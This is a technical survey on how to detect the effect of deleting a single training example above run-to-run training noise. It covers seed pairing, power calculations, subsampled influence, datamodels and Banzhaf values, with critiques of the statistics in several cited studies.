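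The effect of a small change also depends on when it occurs. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 up to a chosen step, copied it, changed the copy slightly and trained both to the end with identical batches and crops. They then measured how far the training loss rose along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. A large rise, or barrier, means that the two runs ended in different low regions of the loss surface. Changing one weight at the start reliably produced such a barrier. Changes of the same size made 0.5% of the way through training produced much lower barriers, and halfway through, only very large changes had any effect.

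Summers and Dinneen seem to contradict this, because they found nearly as much variation when they introduced randomness only after 50 of 500 epochs. But they let the randomness continue to the end of training and measured variation in accuracy, whereas Kwok and colleagues made a single change. Kwok and colleagues note that two models with no barrier between them can still treat individual examples differently, so a low barrier does not guarantee a high ρ for a given query.

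Deleting an example first affects training at the batch where the example would have first appeared. The two runs are identical up to that batch, so the experimenter can save the full-data run just before it and train the second model from there. In training with many epochs, the runs separate during the first epoch, when small changes matter most. In training with a single epoch, an example may not appear until late in the run, and pairing should then work better.

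Besides the weights, such a saved state has to include the optimizer's moments, which are the running averages of past gradients that optimizers such as Adam keep. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) reports that these matter as much as the weights for how small changes grow. The study followed small changes through the training of language models with up to a billion parameters and found that sensitivity was concentrated in certain periods. Stabilizing training at chosen times reduced how often two models disagreed on the most likely next token to 0.83% of cases, but raised the validation loss by 0.11. Stabilizing training to get cleaner comparisons therefore means measuring influence under a slightly worse training recipe.

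Kwok and colleagues found that larger batches, wider and shallower networks, and a slower initial rise in the learning rate make training more stable, while Adam makes it less stable. No combination they tried removed the sensitivity at the start of training. Pre-trained networks were generally much more stable, although for some language tasks more pre-training made later training less stable.

Runs with the same seed don't always differ as much as runs with different seeds. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* repeated one run of the 79-million-parameter model with the same seed and got a perplexity of 39.50 instead of 39.54, a much smaller gap than those between seeds. A single repeat proves little, but it takes little compute and helps show whether pairing is worthwhile before launching hundreds of runs.

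### Predictions that change when one person is removed

Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, used deletion to study whether a decision about one person can depend on someone else's presence in the training data. They define the leave-one-out unfairness of a person x as

LUF(x) = max |P(x gets label k | S) − P(x gets label k | S∖i)|

where the maximum is over every single deletion i and every label k, and the probability is over the randomness of training. Their experiments fixed the initial weights, the seeds and the graphics processor's arithmetic. Each probability was then 0 or 1, so a person counted as affected if any deletion changed their predicted label.

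Researchers trained networks on five datasets and deleted 100 randomly chosen examples one at a time, or 50 for a face-matching task. Predictions changed after at least one of these deletions for about 7% of people in a credit dataset, 10% in a census dataset and 77% of cases in the face-matching task. Every deletion changed at least one other prediction. In the census data, removing a 39-year-old service worker changed 603 predictions, about 2% of the total. One was for a 51-year-old self-employed graduate, whom the original model had classified as a high earner with a confidence of 0.87.

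The shares of predictions affected partly reflect the number of deletions, because each deletion is another chance for a prediction to change. In an earlier face-matching test, removing a single image changed 12% of predictions, while accuracy moved by less than two points. The face-matching program also drew new random pairs of faces in every run, so the runs differed by more than the deleted image. An appendix to *Leave-one-out Unfairness* repeats the test with fixed pairs and 25 deletions. In that version, 69% of cases were still affected, though the model was less accurate.

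Black and Fredrikson found no apparent connection between the service worker and the graduate, and there need not be one, because small changes can grow during training. When they trained 100 models with different seeds and counted changed predictions in the same way, the counts were similar to those from deletions, higher on two datasets and lower on two others. A changed prediction after one deletion is therefore weak evidence that the deleted person mattered. It still supports their argument about fairness, because a decision that any trivial change could reverse is arbitrary whatever the cause. Linear models had far fewer changed predictions on every dataset except the faces, and their changed predictions were mostly cases where the model was close to undecided.

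### Fifty deletions from a small language model

Li and colleagues averaged over seeds to get around this instability. They tested how well two approximate methods predict the effect of deleting single examples. One was their own, LoRIF, and the other was LoGRA, an earlier method that stores compressed gradients. They trained GPT2-small, which has 124 million parameters, on 1,024 sequences of Wikipedia text and used 487 other blocks of text as queries.

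Before computing any scores, Li and colleagues drew 50 training sequences at random as candidates. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 more with a different candidate removed from each, for a total of 2,550 runs. Each run lasted three epochs with batches of eight, or 384 steps. Within a seed, all 51 runs had the same initial weights, order and batches. Removing a candidate shrank its own batch from eight sequences to seven and left later batches unchanged. They also made the arithmetic repeatable and turned off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training.

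For each query and candidate, they averaged the measured change in loss over the 50 seeds and the predicted influence over the 50 full-data models. For each query, they calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects of the 50 candidates. The table gives the mean correlation over all 487 queries.

| Method | Mean rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LoRIF | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.408 |
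| LoGRA | 0.365 | 0.353 to 0.377 |

Both methods clearly do better than chance, and LoRIF does slightly better than LoGRA. But the intervals come from resampling only the queries. Every query shares the same 50 candidates and 2,550 models, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty from drawing other candidates or seeds.

It is also unclear how much of the gap between 0.4 and a perfect 1 comes from the methods, because any noise remaining in the measured effects would lower the correlation even for a perfect method. The experimenters could estimate this noise from the existing runs by averaging the effects over 25 seeds, averaging them over the other 25, and checking how well the two sets of averages agree. They do not report such a check.

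For a given query, the full-data loss is the same for all 50 candidates, so subtracting it cannot change their ranking. The correlations therefore depend on the full-data models only through the predicted scores. The useful pairing here is among the 50 models that were each trained without a different candidate. We would need the full-data models to tell whether each candidate helps or harms.

### Mistakes and how to notice them

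The experimenter can detect shifted batches by recording which examples go into each batch. The records of a full-data run and a deletion run should differ only where the removed example was. Running the deletion program with nothing to delete catches other differences, such as a seed that someone forgot to fix, but it cannot reveal shifted batches. The resulting model should match the full-data model exactly if the arithmetic is repeatable.

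Retuned hyperparameters appear in the training log as a different learning rate or number of steps. The usual cause is an automatic rule, such as stopping when the validation loss stops falling, which can end the two runs at different times. K and Søgaard found that when only the batch size changed, two sets of leave-one-out scores on handwritten digits had a rank correlation of 0.12. Someone who always retunes after changing the data can treat tuning as part of training, but then has to tune both models.

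An undetected duplicate makes an example look unimportant, because the model can still learn from the copy after the example is removed. K and Søgaard illustrate this with two nearly identical points beside a decision boundary. Removing one hardly moves the boundary, but removing both changes it completely. The typical sign of a duplicate is an unusual example whose own loss barely rises after it is deleted. Searching the data for near matches before choosing which examples to delete avoids the problem.

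Candidates chosen for their high scores tend to score lower when measured again. Suppose 1,000 examples have no effect, and noise gives each measured effect a standard deviation of 0.01. The largest measured effect will be about +0.032, but measuring the same example again with new seeds will give an effect around zero. This problem can be serious in practice. When K and Søgaard changed only the initial weights, the top tenths of the digits by leave-one-out score overlapped by 19%, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Experimenters who have to choose candidates by score should therefore measure their effects with seeds that weren't used to choose them.

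## How many runs it takes to see one example above training noise

Averaging over more runs reduces the effect of training noise. The standard error, the typical error of an average, is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many runs.

### Agreement between two sets of scores

K and Søgaard found a near-zero correlation between leave-one-out scores from different initial weights, using 1,000 images of the digits 0 and 1, with 200 queries. They computed all the scores four times, changing only the initial weights. For each query, they correlated the scores between each of the six pairs of initial weights, then averaged over queries and pairs. They also varied the data order alone, and repeated everything on about 800 handwritten letters.

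These correlations show how large the noise is. Let V be the variance of the true average effects across examples, and N the variance that training noise adds to a score from a single run. Two sets of single-run scores then have an expected correlation of

r = V / (V + N)

Averaging each score over k runs divides N by k. The number of runs that brings the correlation up to a target R is therefore

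k = (N / V) × R / (1 − R)

The table applies this formula to their results with R = 0.9.

| What changed between runs | Correlation, digits | Runs per example for 0.9 | Correlation, letters | Runs per example for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.043 | 200 | 0.008 | 1,100 |
| Data order | 0.112 | 70 | 0.004 | 2,200 |

The figures for letters are very rough, because a correlation this close to zero is hard to estimate from four seeds. For the digits, testing 1,000 images at 200 runs each takes 200,000 runs, on a task that a small network solves almost perfectly.

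K and Søgaard conclude that leave-one-out influence is a poor standard for judging other methods, and recommend averaging scores over many states of the model. They argue partly that scores also change with the batch size, which is chosen rather than random. But scores from different batch sizes had a correlation of 0.147 on the digits, higher than scores from different initial weights, so noise alone could explain the disagreement. Averaging over seeds doesn't address their other argument, that influence depends on the rest of the training set.

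### A significance test for every pair

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether each training example's effect on each query differed significantly from zero. They used the 150 handwritten digits from the last section with 900 queries, and 500 CIFAR-10 photographs with 500 queries. They trained with ten seeds and saved the weights after each of the last five epochs, which gave 50 models with each example and 50 without it. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the measured one if the deletion had no effect. The table gives the mean p-value over all pairs of training example and query.

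| Network | What varied | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional layers | Initial weights | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Two convolutional layers | Batches only | 0.025 | 0.487 or 0.623 |
| Three convolutional layers | Initial weights | 0.370 | 0.687 |
| Vision transformer | Batches only | 0.786 | 0.777 |

The paper gives two values for one cell. Also, the main text lists the three-layer results as varying only the batches, but the appendix lists them as varying the initial weights. The table follows the appendix.

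This matters for the paper's claim that larger models give noisier effects. If the appendix is right, adding a layer made almost no difference to the p-values (0.331 against 0.370, and 0.692 against 0.687). The transformer's p-values are much higher than the two-layer network's, but the two models differ in more than size. The transformer had already been trained on other images, and Nguyen and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, slightly fewer than the three-layer network has in total.

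The test itself has a flaw. Let s₁² and s₀² be the variances of the query loss over the T = 50 models without the example and the 50 models with it. Nguyen and colleagues subtract every loss in one group from every loss in the other, which gives 2,500 differences, and treat these as 2,500 independent observations. Their standard error and the correct one for independent models are

used: √(s₁² + s₀²) / T

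correct: √((s₁² + s₀²) / T)

The paper's standard error is too small by a factor of √50, or about 7. Weights saved in consecutive epochs of one run also resemble each other. If the five sets from a run carry no more information than one, each group has only ten independent observations and the factor is about 16. With independent runs and no effect, between 78% and 90% of pairs would come out significant in such a test, and the mean p-value would be between 0.09 and 0.04. The mean of 0.025 for digits is therefore weak support for the paper's conclusion that almost every training image consistently influences every query when the initial weights are fixed.

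However, the means above 0.5 show an error in the opposite direction. A correct test gives a mean p-value of 0.5 when no example has any effect, and less when some do. The error probably arises because the runs with and without an example started from the same initial weights, and the formula ignores this pairing. The pairing would push the mean above 0.5 only if the correlation between paired runs exceeded 0.98, or 0.996 if the five saved models count as one. Correlations that high are possible for tiny datasets, where most of the variation between seeds comes from the initial weights.

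The test is therefore too lenient for independent runs and can be too strict for closely matched ones, so we can't tell from its p-values how many effects are real. A better analysis would average the five losses from each run, take the difference between the two averages for each seed, and apply an ordinary t-test to the ten differences.

The same problem affects the results on dataset size. When the initial weights varied, the mean p-value was 0.058 for 30 digits, 0.714 for 90, 0.331 for 150 and 0.761 for the full set of 60,000. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the results on small datasets as a rise followed by a fall. But all the pairs at a given size share the same ten seeds, so the irregular pattern could be due to chance.

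### The signal appears with hundreds of seeds

In response to this criticism, Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Deleting one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of trained models, so it takes many samples to tell the two distributions apart. A low correlation in a small sample doesn't show that there is no effect to measure.

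Researchers tested this with a small network that predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients. They deleted single examples, retrained with many seeds and recorded the output on one query. They also predicted each result with unrolled differentiation, which tracks, through every training step, the effect of giving an example slightly less weight. For individual runs, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was near zero. It rose as they averaged both over more seeds, and approached 0.9 with hundreds of seeds. The full-data and retrained models used different seeds, so the result does not depend on pairing runs by seed.

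The experiment compares predictions with retraining results, which indirectly puts a lower limit on how repeatable those results are. If two independent sets of averages have a correlation R, no prediction can have an expected correlation above √R with either set. A correlation of 0.9 therefore implies that R is at least 0.81.

This is good evidence that single examples have real average effects, at least in one small network. The number of seeds also fits the 200 runs estimated above for K and Søgaard's digits. Both groups can be right about their own data, because scores from a few runs are almost all noise, while averages over hundreds of runs are not. The differences between the averages were tiny, though, so most would matter little to someone who retrains once.

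### How much outputs vary from run to run

Training noise is much larger for predictions on single images than for average test accuracy. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a nine-layer network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 for each of several training lengths, changing only the seed between runs. After 64 epochs, the average test accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. The networks classified one test image correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. A prediction that is correct with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is about 48 percentage points for the first image and 49 for the second.

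Accuracy is so much steadier because errors on different images are nearly independent. Both images were classified correctly in 21.83% of runs, against the 21.97% that independence predicts. If all errors were independent, the variance of accuracy on n test images would be

(1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of runs that classify image i correctly. This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the measured 0.149. The small excess reflects real differences in quality between runs. Jordan estimates that accuracy on an unlimited supply of new images would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. Accordingly, the quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test set were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

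Most of the noise in test accuracy therefore comes from the limited size of the test set, and an experimenter who cares about average accuracy can reduce it by using more test images. If the noise fell from 0.149 points to 0.033, detecting the same effect would take a twentieth as many runs.

For tasks with two classes, Jordan also derives a formula for predicting the noise before training many models. The variance of test accuracy is approximately the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test images. A classifier with 5% errors on 10,000 test images should have a standard deviation of about 0.16 points. The formula assumes that real differences in quality between runs are small and that runs are calibrated as a group, meaning that among images that 30% of runs label "cat", about 30% really are cats. On 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, the formula explained 99.6% of the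 variation in the measured noise.

Shorter training makes each run noisier, which cancels most of the compute it saves. After 4 epochs, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.56 points, almost all of it from real differences in quality between runs. Training for 4 epochs instead of 64 cuts the compute per run by a factor of 16, but the extra noise raises the number of runs needed by a factor of 14. The result also applies to a different training recipe. Leaving out random flips and crops produced 3.5 times as much variance as removing 80% of the training data, although both lowered accuracy to about 87.5%.

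### The number of runs for one example

Suppose that a model trained on all the data answers a query correctly in half of all runs. An experimenter trains k models with the example and k without it, and compares the shares that answer correctly. Each answer counts as 0 or 1 and has a variance of ½ × ½ = ¼, so the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(¼/k + ¼/k) = √(1/(2k))

At the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter reports an effect when the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A true effect of exactly that size would go unnoticed half the time. To detect it in 80% of experiments (a power of 80%), the true effect δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Setting δ = 2.80 SE and solving for k gives

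k = 2.80² / (2δ²) ≈ 3.92 / δ²

| Effect on the query, in percentage points | Runs with the example | Runs without it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 44 | 44 |
| 15 | 174 | 174 |
| 5 | 1,570 | 1,570 |
| 1 | 39,200 | 39,200 |
| 0.1 | 3.9 million | 3.9 million |

These numbers are slightly too high for large effects, because the variance falls as the share of correct answers moves away from one half. For an effect of 15 points, the exact variances give 167 runs. For any output, with variances σ₁² without the example and σ₀² with it, the formula is

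k = 7.85 (σ₁² + σ₀²) / δ²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. A few applications show how much the number depends on the measurement:

- If deleting an example lowers the share of correct answers from 95% to 94%, the experimenter needs about 8,200 runs of each kind, a fifth of the number for a query near 50%.
- In the four-seed example from the section on choosing a quantity, the average effect on the loss was 0.02. Detecting it would take about 30 runs of each kind without pairing and 25 pairs with it, so four seeds could not settle even the sign.
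- Suppose an example raises accuracy by 15 points on one of 10,000 test images and affects no others. It raises test accuracy by 0.0015 points. With Jordan's standard deviation of 0.149 points, detecting this takes about 155,000 runs of each kind, against 174 when the experimenter measures the affected image itself.

In the test used by Nguyen and colleagues, a p-value of 0.69 means that the average effect is about 0.8% of the standard deviation of the difference between two unpaired runs. By the formula, detecting a true effect of that size without pairing would take about 125,000 runs of each kind. Their broader conclusion that noise is usually much larger than the effect of a single example therefore holds, despite the faulty standard error.

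With very few runs, some statistical tests cannot give a significant result. The Mann–Whitney test, for example, uses only the ranking of the results. With three runs that include the example and three that omit it, there are 20 equally likely ways to divide the six ranks between the two groups, and two of them separate the groups completely. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.10, as *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes for its comparison of two training methods. With four runs of each kind, the minimum is 0.03. Testing 50 deletions with at most a 5% risk of any false alarm requires a p-value below 0.001 for each, which takes at least seven runs of each kind even if the groups separate perfectly.

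When many candidates are compared with the same full-data models, training more full-data models than models per candidate reduces the total number of runs needed. For m candidates with k runs each and k₀ full-data runs, each unpaired comparison has a variance proportional to 1/k + 1/k₀, and the total number of runs is mk + k₀. For a given variance, this total is smallest when k₀ = √m × k. For 50 candidates and an effect of 15 points, about 100 runs per candidate and 700 on the full data are enough, for a total of 5,700 runs, compared with 8,900 when every group has 174.

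### Measurements on language models

Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an older language model, 1,000 times each to recognize whether two sentences have the same meaning. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger one, so detecting the same effect would take almost eight times as many runs with the larger model. Most of the smaller model's variation came from the limited test set, as on CIFAR-10, while nearly all of the larger model's came from real differences in quality between runs. The larger model's fine-tuning was unstable, so this result does not show that larger language models are noisier in general.

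Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, compared training noise with the effect of changing the data. They drew several hundred random halves of each of three training sets and trained 20 or 40 models on each half, 28,000 runs in total. For each query, they divided the variance between seeds by the variance between halves. The median ratio λ was 3.43 for a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for BERT on the question-answering task QNLI, and 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles.

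For the language models, replacing a random half of the data therefore matters more than changing the seed. Deleting one example is a far smaller change, and a rough calculation shows how much smaller. Assume that the effects of single examples simply add up. Each example is in a given half with probability ½, so it contributes about a quarter of its squared effect to the variance between halves. If w is the typical (root-mean-square) effect of one of n examples, that variance is nw²/4, and

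noise variance / w² = λn/4

The table combines this ratio with the formula for the number of runs.

| Task | Training examples | λ | Noise (SD) relative to a typical effect | Runs of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nine-layer network | 50,000 | 3.43 | 207 times | 670,000 |
| QNLI, BERT | 50,000 | 0.19 | 49 times | 37,000 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 4,656 | 0.39 | 21 times | 7,100 |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. An example with ten times the typical effect needs a hundredth of the runs. But if examples interact, part of the variance between halves comes from the interactions, so the effects of single examples are smaller than the calculation assumes. The GPT-2 figure leaves out noise that affects all halves equally at a given seed, so it applies to paired runs.

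Both language models started from fixed, pre-trained weights, which removes one of the main sources of noise. For training from scratch at large scale, *Signal and Noise* (2025) says that repeated runs with different seeds take too much compute. It proposes measuring how much a benchmark score varies between the last checkpoints of a single run. This takes almost no extra compute, but it misses any difference between runs that persists to the end of training, such as a lasting effect of the initial weights. An experimenter who used it to estimate the noise in a deletion experiment could therefore plan too few runs.

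### The cost of scoring every example

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, work out the cost of measuring the memorization score of every example by direct deletion. A standard error of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs without each example, and hence

total runs ≈ n / σ²

For 50,000 examples and a standard error of 0.1, the formula gives five million runs, but this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The variance of a correct-or-incorrect outcome is at most ¼, so 25 runs with each example removed are enough, or 1.25 million in total. The runs on the full data add little to that total, since all examples share them.

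A standard error of 0.1, or 10 percentage points, is also coarse. It gives 80% power only for effects of 28 points or more. Testing at the 5% significance level would produce about 2,500 false alarms per query if no example had any effect. Keeping the risk of even one false alarm per query at 5% requires a p-value below one in a million. Finding effects of 15 points at that level takes about 365 runs without each example, or 18 million in total. Detecting effects of 1 point takes about a billion runs in total, even at the 5% level.

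Five million runs is 83 times as many as Jordan made for one training length. If each run took one minute on one graphics processor, they would take 9.5 years on a single processor, or three and a half days on a thousand. At one hour per run, they would take 570 processor-years. Deleting each example in turn and retraining is therefore conceivable for a small image classifier, but the computing time rises in proportion to both the number of examples and the length of a run.

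Feldman and Zhang mention an earlier study by Carlini and colleagues that looked for individual MNIST training digits that influence individual test digits and found none. Feldman and Zhang did find such pairs in MNIST, using models trained on random subsets. They take the earlier failure as confirmation that direct deletion is infeasible even on MNIST. One failed attempt cannot prove that, but the calculation above indicates why the method is inefficient. Each run leaves out one example and provides information about only that example, although the other 49,999 were used in training.

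## Removing random subsets to score every example at once

A run that leaves out a random 30% of the data tests every example at once, because each example is either in the training subset or not. After a few thousand such runs, an experimenter can pick any example and compare the models trained with it to those trained without it. The other examples vary at random in both groups, so their effects roughly cancel. The experimenter can then regroup the same models for the next example.

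### The estimator step by step

Feldman and Zhang used this method to estimate influence and memorization scores for image classifiers:

1. Draw t random subsets of the n training examples, each of size m.
2. Train one model on each subset.
3. Record which queries each model classifies correctly.
4. For training example i and query q, take the share of correct answers among models whose subset contained i, and subtract the share among the other models.

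For a memorization score, the query is example i itself. Only step 2 involves training, so adding more queries costs little.

The target is the subsampled influence,

influence_m(i, q) = E[c(q, I + i) − c(q, I)]

where I is a random set of m − 1 other examples, and c is 1 if a model trained on the given set answers q correctly and 0 otherwise. The mean is over both the random sets and training noise. This is the expected leave-one-out influence of i, averaged over random datasets of size m.

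A case with four examples and subsets of two shows how the estimator reuses runs.

| Training subset | A, B | A, C | A, D | B, C | B, D | C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query correct | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |

Models are correct exactly when D is left out of training, so D scores −1. A, B and C each score 2/3 − 1/3 = +1/3, even though the result on the query depends only on D. This happens because every subset has two members, so a subset that includes A is less likely to include D. Step 4 therefore compares an example with the average of the others, much as replacing it would.

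This distortion is large with four examples and negligible with 50,000. In CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 photographs in 100 classes, accuracy was 72.3% when Feldman and Zhang trained on 70% of the data and 76.1% when they trained on all of it. Each extra example therefore raised accuracy by about 0.00025 percentage points on average. In their proof, they avoid the distortion by training half the models on m examples and half on m − 1. In their experiments, they used only subsets of size m, which halved the number of runs.

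### The error bound

Let p be the smaller of m/n and 1 − m/n. Feldman and Zhang prove that the expected squared error of each score is at most

1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t) + e^(−pt/16)/2

The first two terms come from averaging over a limited number of models with and without the example. The third covers the unlikely case that very few subsets contain the example, or that very few omit it. They used m = 0.7n and t = 4,000 for CIFAR-100, so p = 0.3 and the bound is

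1/1,200 + 1/2,800 + (a negligible term) = 0.00119

The square root gives a standard error of at most 0.035. The number of examples does not appear in the formula, so 4,000 runs give this precision for a dataset of any size, as long as m/n stays the same.

The bound is also loose. About 2,800 models include a given example and 1,200 omit it. A correct-or-incorrect outcome has a variance of at most ¼, so the standard error is at most √(¼/2,800 + ¼/1,200) = 0.017. Matching this by deleting one example at a time would take about 840 runs without each example, or 42 million runs for 50,000 examples.

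Feldman and Zhang checked how repeatable their scores were by running the procedure twice on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 models each time. From each run, they selected the pairs in which a training image had an influence of at least 0.15 on a test image. About 82% of the pairs selected in each run were also selected in the other.

The method still requires a lot of computation. At the speeds they report, one CIFAR-100 run took about four hours on a graphics processor, so 4,000 runs took 1.8 processor-years. For ImageNet, they trained 2,000 models at about 50 hours each on eight processors, or roughly 90 processor-years. They tried to save time by training one network on all the CIFAR-100 data and then retraining only its last layer on each subset. This made training 720 times faster, but the number of examples with a memorization score above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38. The earlier layers had already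 learned from every example, so leaving an example out when retraining the last layer did not remove most of its effect.

### How removing many examples strengthens the signal

Suppose again that the effects of examples simply add up. Let zⱼ be 1 if example j is in the subset and 0 if not, let wⱼ be its effect, and let ε be training noise with variance σ². The output of a run is then

y = constant + Σ wⱼzⱼ + ε

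If each example enters the subset independently with probability a, then zⱼ has a variance of a(1 − a). With w again standing for the root-mean-square effect, the variance that comes from the choice of data was nw²/4 for the random halves in the last section, and in general it is

s² = n a(1 − a) w²

Deleting one typical example produces a squared change of w². Random subsets therefore multiply the signal variance by n a(1 − a), which is 10,500 for 50,000 examples and a = 0.7.

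However, this variance comes from all the examples together. When an experimenter compares models with and without example i, the changing effects of the other examples act as extra noise. The variance of i's score is

(σ² + s²) / (t a(1 − a))

while k direct deletions of each example, compared with a well-measured full-data average, give σ²/k. For equal precision, random subsets reduce the total number of runs by a factor of

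n a(1 − a) / (1 + 1/λ)

where λ = σ²/s² is the ratio that Vary and colleagues measured on random halves. With their values, the factor is about 9,700 for their CIFAR-10 network, 2,000 for BERT on QNLI and 330 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2. The language models benefit less because λ is lower, so most of the variation between runs comes from the other examples.

With R seeds per subset and N runs in total, the variance of a score is (R s² + σ²) / (N a(1 − a)), which is smallest at R = 1, so each run should use a new subset. With N unchanged, training five seeds on each subset would almost double the variance for the CIFAR-10 network and more than quadruple it for BERT.

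The additive approximation fails when examples can substitute for each other, as duplicates do, or are useful only together. If either of two duplicates is enough for a correct answer, no fixed w₁ and w₂ can describe both the effect of removing one and the effect of removing both.

### Datamodels

Subtracting averages ignores which other examples happened to be in each subset. Regression can account for them. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, fit a separate linear function for each query that predicts a model's output from the list of examples in its training subset:

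predicted output = θ₀ + Σ θⱼzⱼ

The coefficient θⱼ is the estimated effect of including example j. The function depends only on which examples are included, not on what the images look like. The researchers chose the hard margin as the output rather than correctness, partly because least squares suits continuous outputs better.

They choose the coefficients to minimize

(1/t) Σₖ (predicted outputₖ − actual outputₖ)² + γ Σⱼ |θⱼ|

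The second term makes this a LASSO regression. It sets many coefficients to exactly zero, which matches the assumption that a prediction depends on relatively few training examples. Each query has its own penalty γ, chosen using models held out from the fit. Without the penalty, a regression fit to 300,000 trained models predicted worse than one fit to 10,000 models with the best penalty. When the query is itself a training example, the fit leaves out all subsets that contain it.

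The table gives the number of models trained for CIFAR-10 and for Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a set of satellite images with 21,404 training examples.

| Share of the data kept | CIFAR-10 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 | none |
| 20% | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| 50% | 300,000 | 150,000 |
| 75% | 600,000 | 300,000 |

Fast training code made this possible. A CIFAR-10 model trained on half the data took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight processors could train 300,000 of them in about a week.

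To test the fit, Ilyas and colleagues drew new random halves of CIFAR-10, trained 100 models on each and averaged their margins. The correlation between predicted and average margins was above 0.99. This correlation pools all 10,000 test images, and some images are much easier than others on any subset, so predicting only each image's average margin across subsets would also give a substantial correlation. A plot for three randomly chosen images shows that the linear relationship also holds within single images, which is better evidence that the coefficients describe the effect of the training data.

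Averaging over 100 models per subset matters for this test, although repeated seeds are wasteful for fitting predictions. According to Vary and colleagues, training noise reduces the correlation of even perfect predictions to 1/√(1 + λ/R) when each subset has R seeds. At their CIFAR-10 value of λ, the correlation is 0.48 with one seed and 0.98 with 100. They also show that two seeds per subset are enough to estimate the noise and correct the correlation for it.

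Ilyas and colleagues prove that when models are trained on random halves of the data, fitting a datamodel to correctness with ordinary least squares gives the same scores as Feldman and Zhang's method of subtracting averages, up to a constant factor, as the number of runs grows. In practice, the datamodels they fitted predicted outputs much better than Feldman and Zhang's scores did, which they attribute to the LASSO penalty, the larger number of models and the use of margins instead of correctness.

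Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) show in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* that if only k of N examples have an effect, their LASSO estimator needs a number of runs proportional to k log N, which can be far fewer than N. The assumption that few examples have an effect is reasonable for a few maliciously planted images, but less so for a typical photo that thousands of similar photos help to classify.

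### Shapley and Banzhaf values

Two scores from game theory average an example's contribution over datasets of many sizes. The theory treats examples as players and the quality U(S) of a model trained on subset S as the players' joint result. The contribution of i to S is U(S + i) − U(S). For n examples, the scores are

Shapley value = (1/n) Σ_s (average contribution of i to subsets with s other examples)

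Banzhaf value = average contribution of i to all 2ⁿ⁻¹ subsets of the other examples

where s runs from 0 to n − 1. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every subset size, and the Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every subset. Most subsets contain about half the examples, so the Banzhaf value depends almost entirely on datasets of about that size. For 50,000 examples, 95% of all subsets have between 24,780 and 25,220 members.

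The Banzhaf and Shapley values can both be computed by including each example other than i with probability p and measuring the contribution of i. Fixing p at ½ gives the Banzhaf value. Drawing p uniformly between 0 and 1 makes every subset size equally likely, and Lin and colleagues prove that this gives the Shapley value. Fixing p at 0.7 gives nearly the same quantity as Feldman and Zhang's subsampled influence with m = 0.7n, and leave-one-out is the limit as p approaches 1.

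The average over uniformly random subsets that Feldman and Zhang describe is the Banzhaf value, although they say their score at m = n/2 is closely related to the Shapley value.

Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, argue that the Banzhaf value is the semivalue least sensitive to training noise. A semivalue is a weighted average of an example's contributions, where the weights depend only on subset size. For each semivalue, Wang and Jia calculate a safety margin, which is the smallest total change in the models' results that could reverse the order of two examples, assuming that the examples differ by at least a fixed amount at every subset size. The Banzhaf value has the largest margin. With ten examples, its margin is 16 times that of leave-one-out, and the Shapley value's is 5.8 times that of leave-one-out.

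Suppose an experimenter trains one model on each of the 1,024 subsets of a set of ten examples, and each result has independent noise with standard deviation σ.

| Score | Noise in the score (SD) | Models used |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.41σ | 2 |
| Shapley | 0.22σ | 1,024 |
| Banzhaf | 0.06σ | 1,024 |

With ten examples, the Shapley value of one example gives a tenth of its weight to a single comparison, between the model trained on all ten and the model trained on the other nine, so the noise in those two models barely averages out. The Banzhaf value spreads its weight evenly over all 1,024 models, one for each subset of the examples.

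Much of the advantage over leave-one-out comes from using more models. If all 1,024 runs went to one leave-one-out comparison, its noise would also fall to 0.06σ. But scoring all ten examples this way would mean dividing the runs between 11 datasets, which raises the noise to 0.15σ. With the same 1,024 runs, the Banzhaf value has a noise of 0.06σ for every example.

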